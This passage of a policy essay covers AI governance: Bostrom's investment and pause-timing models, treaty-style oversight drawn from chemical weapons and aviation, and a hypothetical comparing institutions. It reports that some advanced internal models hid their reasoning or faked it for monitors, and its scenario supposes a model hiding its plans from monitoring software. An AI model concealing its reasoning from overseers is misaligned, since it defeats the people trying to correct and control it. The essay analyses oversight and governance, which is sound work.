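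One commenter worried that executives could design a superintelligence to favour themselves over other people, including their own shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials also misuse their positions. Under OGI, both the company and the government would have to approve a risky system, while a national project would need only the government's approval.

A second veto is valuable if the two sides judge independently. But Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, and suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials working inside the company. Close cooperation would help the company and the government respond to a crisis in hours, but it could also stop them from judging independently, especially if the officials hoped to work for the company later.

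Another reader thought the proposal would let companies do as they liked and didn't address the risk of an AI trying to take over the world. Bostrom replied that the government would regulate the companies and that every governance model faces the danger of an uncontrollable AI. His reply is fair as a comparison between models, but it also means that the case for OGI depends heavily on the competence of a regulator that the paper does not design.

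A commenter doubted that OGI would work in China, citing weaker property rights and more interference by the Communist Party. Bostrom said this made a Chinese version less likely, but not less attractive if it came about. He conceded to a reader who wanted to halt AGI altogether that OGI would presumably be the wrong approach for that aim. But he thought people were more likely to succeed in aligning AI with human intentions than in shutting it down.

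### When to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that humans could control might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal illness. The patient may be right to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

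The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everyone would have a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death and would live about 1,400 more years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence would raise the average only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

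In a fuller version, safety research reduces the risk while people wait. The best time to launch is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of a catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

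Suppose the risk today is 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Then r is about 0.105, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The number in the square brackets is about 2.68, and the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 19%. The average person could expect about 910 more years, compared with 700 if the launch happened today, but 21% of the people now alive would die during the wait.

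*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many other cases, including these:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
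| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The longest waits come when the danger is very high and research reduces it slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the danger quickly, and often pointless if progress is very slow.

The constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At that rate, a fifth of humanity dies in under ten years, but the actual rate is now about 0.75%, because most people are not yet old. With the lower rate, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The best answer is probably between the two, since the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

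The choice of whose interests to count makes an even bigger difference. The model leaves out everyone who might be born in the future. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom calculated that if all possible future lives count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the new paper as a striking change from his earlier caution. But his 2014 book, which gave priority to reducing existential risk, also noted that people already alive would gain from faster progress.

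The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, or as the one he endorses overall. A ministry should therefore not use his waiting times as policy. Voters are all existing people, but many care what happens to their descendants and would not accept a 19% chance of extinction in return for a longer life.

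### Which pause would help most

Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to happen shortly after a company becomes able to build AGI, when researchers can examine the actual system. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing before launch, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". One scenario starts with a 50% risk and five years of slow safety progress before AGI. After that, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then by 25% over the next year. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years and leaves a risk of about 20% at launch.

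Safety tests could improve the decision about when to launch. In another version of the model, officials do not know how dangerous the system is, but a dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. For the same development timetable, this lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. Whoever controls the pause therefore needs reliable testers and the freedom to change the launch date.

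A leading company could start such a pause alone, using up its lead over competitors. Bostrom finds this fairly attractive because the pause ends when somebody catches up. But a lead of a few months would allow little extra testing. A government could require a longer pause, at the risk of moving research into military projects or letting a temporary ban become permanent. An international ban could cover more developers, but it would need strict enforcement and might be even harder to end.

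Bostrom also warns that an early pause could waste public support. If nothing bad happened, people might reject a later pause that would be more useful. Chips and algorithms could meanwhile improve, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. The Sanders–Casar pause would begin whatever stage developers had reached, so it could come much earlier than Bostrom recommends.

That criticism assumes officials would recognise AGI when it arrived. Even METR could not measure precisely how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a system can improve itself within weeks, a ministry that waits for clear evidence of AGI may miss the period when a pause would help most. Supporters of the bill can reasonably prefer to stop too early, especially if they expect the danger to be high and safety research to be slow.

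### A ministry that can stop a company without taking it over

The proposals in Bostrom's two recent papers require different things of the government. OGI works best if investors believe that officials will leave the company's ownership alone, while a well-timed pause needs officials who can stop the company's most valuable work. Bostrom says the two are compatible, since the government in his model could halt development until a company met safety standards. American defence contractors already operate under a similar arrangement. They have private shareholders, but government staff work in their factories and officials decide which foreign customers they may supply.

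Investors would still want to know when regulation amounts to seizure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its nuclear plants to close early. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim under an investment treaty, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion. If treaties protected AI investors as strongly, a ministry might hesitate to stop a dangerous project because of the compensation it could owe. American law would be more favorable to a short pause. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

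Congress could make the distinction explicit in the law creating a ministry. The law could let officials suspend training or release after a failed safety test, and state that shareholders would keep their property but receive no compensation for the delay. It could also forbid the ministry from taking shares, transferring model weights to another company or using a suspension to force a sale. These limits would conflict with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would have the Energy Department consider nationalisation. They would also have made it harder for the Pentagon to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act.

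These protections could slow the government's response to an emergency. If a company lost control of a superintelligence, or its executives tried to use one to seize power, the government might need to take over its computers at once. A court order for temporary control would be safer than a general power of seizure, but judges might have only hours to decide. Investors could probably accept a narrow exception for such emergencies, as bank shareholders accept that regulators can take over a failing bank.

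A ministry would also have to be ready before the pause, because setting up a new department could easily take longer than Bostrom's 1.3-year pause. It would need its testers and legal powers while developers were still approaching AGI, even though officials would not yet use their power to halt the developers' work.

Ending a pause may be harder than starting one. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. People would blame ministers for approving a launch that went wrong, but few would blame them for deaths that an earlier cure might have prevented. A fixed expiry date would force a decision, and officials could extend the pause only by publishing test results that justified the extension.

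A pause by one country alone would also face foreign competition. Sacks's estimate of the American lead, six to nine months, is about half the length of the 1.3-year pause in Bostrom's example. A ministry would need China to pause as well for the remaining months. Bostrom suggests that the two countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

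## How a ministry and an international body could divide the work

Even if the United States and China agreed to pause together, each government would have to order its own companies to comply. Most treaties on dangerous technology work this way. International organisations rarely have police or courts that can make a company obey, so the treaty binds governments, and each government passes a law that binds the companies on its territory. A national office then issues licences, collects records and admits international inspectors. A ministry for AI could fill this role under a treaty on superintelligence.

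A treaty may have little force inside a country that has not passed a law to carry it out. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that Texas did not have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because Congress had passed no law to put the judgment into effect. An American developer could make the same argument against an order from an international AI agency.

### Chemical weapons: an authority in every country

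The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass laws against chemical weapons and to name a National Authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites around the world. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), the authority also coordinates everyone in the country whose work the treaty affects, such as customs officers, police and chemical companies. Each country decides what form its authority takes, so it need not be a separate ministry.

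Britain's authority is an office inside its energy ministry, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how the convention is carried out. The convention lets a country hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, and only for permitted purposes. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 therefore requires a licence to make, keep or use them, and 11 organisations received one in 2025. The act also requires companies to supply information and admit OPCW inspectors. The office collects information from about 350 organisations a year and sends the required declarations to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors made five visits in 2025 and left no issue unresolved.

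Three of those visits were to producers of ordinary organic chemicals. Britain listed 66 such producers, so at that rate each could expect an inspection about once every 22 years. Inspectors of AI would have to come much more often, because a developer can finish a training run in months. They could probably visit that often, since there are far fewer giant data centres than chemical plants.

The United States took longer to put the convention into practice. The treaty came into force in April 1997, Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and American chemical companies had their first inspections in 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI law had the same exception, a president could keep inspectors out of the data centres that most worried other governments. Washington also divides the work between departments,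 with the State Department serving as the National Authority and the Commerce Department dealing with the chemical industry, so an AI treaty would not force Congress to give all the work to one department.

Naming a national authority is easier than passing the laws a treaty requires. By July 2025, 192 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had named one, but only 130 had laws covering all the basic requirements, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). That leaves 62 countries with an authority but incomplete laws or none. The figures come from governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 members that had reported no law answered that year's request for an update. Under an AI treaty, a gap in the law of a country without large data centres would do little harm at first, but it could become serious if a developer moved there to avoid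 the rules.

### Aviation: auditing the regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) checks governments more directly. It has audited national aviation regulators since 1999 and monitored them continuously since 2013. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a safety system, including an aviation law, qualified inspectors and a way to make airlines fix problems. By January 2025 the programme had reached 187 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

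ICAO cannot punish a country that fails to meet its standards, but other countries can. The American FAA assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet those standards, and can restrict airlines from countries that fail. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any until September 2023, when Mexico's regulator met the standards again. This gave the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator, which is unusual for a regulated industry.

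A regulator that does well in an audit can still make wrong decisions. Other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, so the FAA's mistakes affected passengers in Indonesia and Ethiopia. An AI ministry with excellent laws and staff could likewise approve a dangerous model. Foreign governments would probably want a second opinion on the most capable models, even if they trusted the ministry that approved them.

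### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the aviation system to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards with national regulators and then certify countries, while the regulators would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues take no firm position on whether a country should have one AI regulator or several, but expect a single one to work better, partly because a legislature would not have to write separate rules for every use of AI.

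Under their example of a standard, a country would need three kinds of licence:

- for developing and deploying any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft would ban training
- for companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Countries might have to adopt these restrictions to get their own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violation because each hopes another will take on the burden. With that requirement, the penalty would already be in every member's law, and governments would have to agree to avoid applying it.

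The arrangement also protects commercial secrets, because American officials would examine American models and the international staff would mainly examine the officials' work. Smaller countries that could not afford their own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes this kind of oversight as more intrusive than setting standards alone, though it notes that some observers also want inspections of large data centres.

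The import rule looks much harder to apply now than it did in 2023. AI writes a large share of new software, so a ban on products that rely on uncertified AI could cover an ordinary car or washing machine. Customs officers could hardly tell which model helped write the code. A narrower ban on selling access to uncertified models would be practical, but it would miss systems kept for internal use.

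It is also doubtful whether anyone would refuse a certificate to the United States or China. Losing access to the American market would hurt Mexico much more than losing access to the Mexican market would hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could collapse if a few large markets left. Their proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, so a national superintelligence project run by the military would need no licence. Two of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which would benefit from one set of rules worldwide, although the licences would also restrict its data centres.

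### Four institutions that depend on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines several of the ideas that other proposals treat as alternatives. Each institution would strengthen the others:

| Institution | What it would do | What it would need from a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Require notice of large training runs, then risk assessments and perhaps approval | Licences, data-centre audits and the power to halt a run |
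| International AI Agency | Set common standards and check that countries follow them | Records, test results and access for inspectors |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop sales of the best chips to countries that fail the agency's checks | Export licences and a register of chips |
| Allied partnership | Train the largest models in a project that the United States leads | Money, security and safety assessments |

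This differs from certification mainly in that the agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments, and might eventually inspect them itself. The chips agreement draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear countries unless it is under international safeguards. Withholding chips could work because they go out of date within a few years, so a developer has to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier.

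The partnership would start with a pilot project. If that went well, chipmakers would sell the partnership their newest chips first, or exclusively, and private developers would join it or work with older chips. According to the paper, the US government would probably make the final decisions. Allies would hear about them and could object or leave, but they would probably have no vote. The international agency could also inspect the partnership, which would give allies information that did not come through the US government.

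The paper rates this partnership above private companies and a purely national project for legitimacy and safety, but below both for feasibility. These ratings are the author's judgements. The order in which the institutions are created matters as much as their design. The paper expects the process to take years or decades. The IAEA got its standard inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, only the domestic rules have much chance of being ready.

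According to the paper, China probably would not belong to the agency at first, because of the chip controls and American fears of spying. Chinese developers would then face no inspections, and the United States would still have to rely on export controls and intelligence. There would also be no agreed way to warn Beijing about a dangerous model.

### An unreleased model and a rival six months behind

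Such a warning may soon be necessary. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November 2026, is based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. In internal tests, some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

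Mills reports that people inside the companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Mills's two dozen sources are anonymous and too few to represent thousands of employees, but OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with their account.

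A hypothetical company in country A has a model like this. On day 0, its staff discover that the model has been hiding its plans from their monitoring software. They think they need a year to fix the problem. A rival in country B is six months behind, so it will have an equally capable model on day 180. These numbers are illustrative.

**With only a task force**, the company decides whether to tell anyone. Its lawyers worry about an investigation, so it waits until day 10. The task force meets on day 14 and asks the company to stop using the model. The company agrees not to release it, but keeps using it to write code and design the next model. Nobody can order the company to stop unless another agency finds an existing law that applies, and a court might need until day 100 to decide whether it does.

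Country B's government receives no official notice. The rival picks up a rumour, concludes that the company has made a breakthrough, and hires more staff. On day 180 the rival releases its own model, perhaps with the same flaw. The company's investors now ask why it is holding back its model when a competitor is already selling one. The task force has delayed release by at most six months and has not delayed research, though its experts may have used the time to warn banks and power companies.

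**A department with licensing power** learns of the problem on day 1, because the company's charter requires a report within 24 hours. An inspector stationed at the company can check the report against the test records. On day 3 the secretary orders the company to stop all use of the model except safety research on isolated computers. The order lasts 30 days, and on day 33 an independent commission extends it. The company can challenge the order in court but must obey it in the meantime.

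The rival carries on. The department can warn country B through diplomats, but officials there may suspect a trick to slow their company down. It can also keep the rival's model out of country A's market, but the rival can still use it at home. By day 150 the company's researchers are five months into a year's work. The secretary has to choose between lifting the order too early and letting country B take the lead.

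Even so, the order may have made the world safer. Suppose each model had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster if its developer kept using it. The risk with both in use would be 36%, and stopping one would reduce it to 20%. The benefit would be smaller if both models had the same flaw, because they would then be likely to fail in the same circumstances.

**With an inspection body as well**, the department still gives the order on day 3, and on day 7 it sends the body a description of the test and the warning signs, but not the weights or the training method. The body passes the warning to country B's AI ministry the next day. That ministry has its own licensing law, so it can make the rival run the same test. The rival finds early signs of the problem by day 30, and the ministry suspends its work on day 35. From day 45, inspectors visit the largest data centres in both countries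 every month to check that neither company has restarted. Both companies now have time for a full year of safety research, and they can share some of the results.

The international body has passed a warning between two ministries and given each a reason to believe that the other is enforcing the halt, but it has not stopped anyone itself. If country B's ministry had no power over its companies, it could only have forwarded the warning.

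Country B could also refuse to act. Suppose the body reports this on day 60, and the other members stop selling chips to country B on day 90. The rival had planned to use 100,000 chips for the first 90 days and 200,000 for the next 90, or 27 million chip-days in all. With only the first 100,000, it needs 270 days instead of 180. This delays the rival by three months, but it still finishes about three months before the safety research does. Country B's officials would be more likely to cooperate if their own experts could run the test on the company's model, perhaps at a site in a third country.

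**In a joint project** that includes both countries, the company and its former rival work for the same organisation. The staff tell the project's director on day 0, and the director stops the model that day. Representatives of both governments hear about it on day 1, and work can restart only if the governing board votes to allow it. The project has no lawful competitor, so the researchers can take the whole year.

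The danger is that a member leaves. If country B pulls out on day 60, its engineers take home what they have learned about the model. They might rebuild it in four months and have it running on day 180, as the separate rival would have done. They would also know about the flaw, which could make them more careful. If country B had never joined, the project would be in the same position as the department, able to stop its own work but not the rival's.

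### The institutions compared

The table assumes that each institution exists and has the powers its supporters want for it.

| | Learning what developers do | Permitting or stopping work | Owning or directing it | Reaching developers abroad | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | What companies volunteer, plus what members can demand under existing law | Can only ask | Only through members' contracts | Diplomacy | The president, who can also abolish it |
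| Department with licensing power | Compulsory reports and its own inspectors | Yes, at home | Only if the law allows it | Export controls and access to the home market | Courts, the legislature and voters |
| Certification body | Audits of national regulators | No; national regulators do this | No | Trade restrictions on uncertified countries | Member states |
| Inspection body | Declarations and visits to data centres | No; it reports breaches | No | Yes, in countries that have joined | Member states, some of which may have a veto |
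| Department with an inspection body | Both national and international checks | Each government stops its own companies | Only if national law allows it | Yes, if the other country's ministry can act | National courts at home, member states abroad |
| Joint project | Direct access to its own work | Yes, for its own work | Yes | Only if their countries join or accept its limits | Its governing board, where the largest member may dominate |
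| Open global investment | Company disclosures and a national regulator | The national regulator | Companies and their shareholders | Foreigners can invest, but rivals remain free | Shareholders, courts and the home government |
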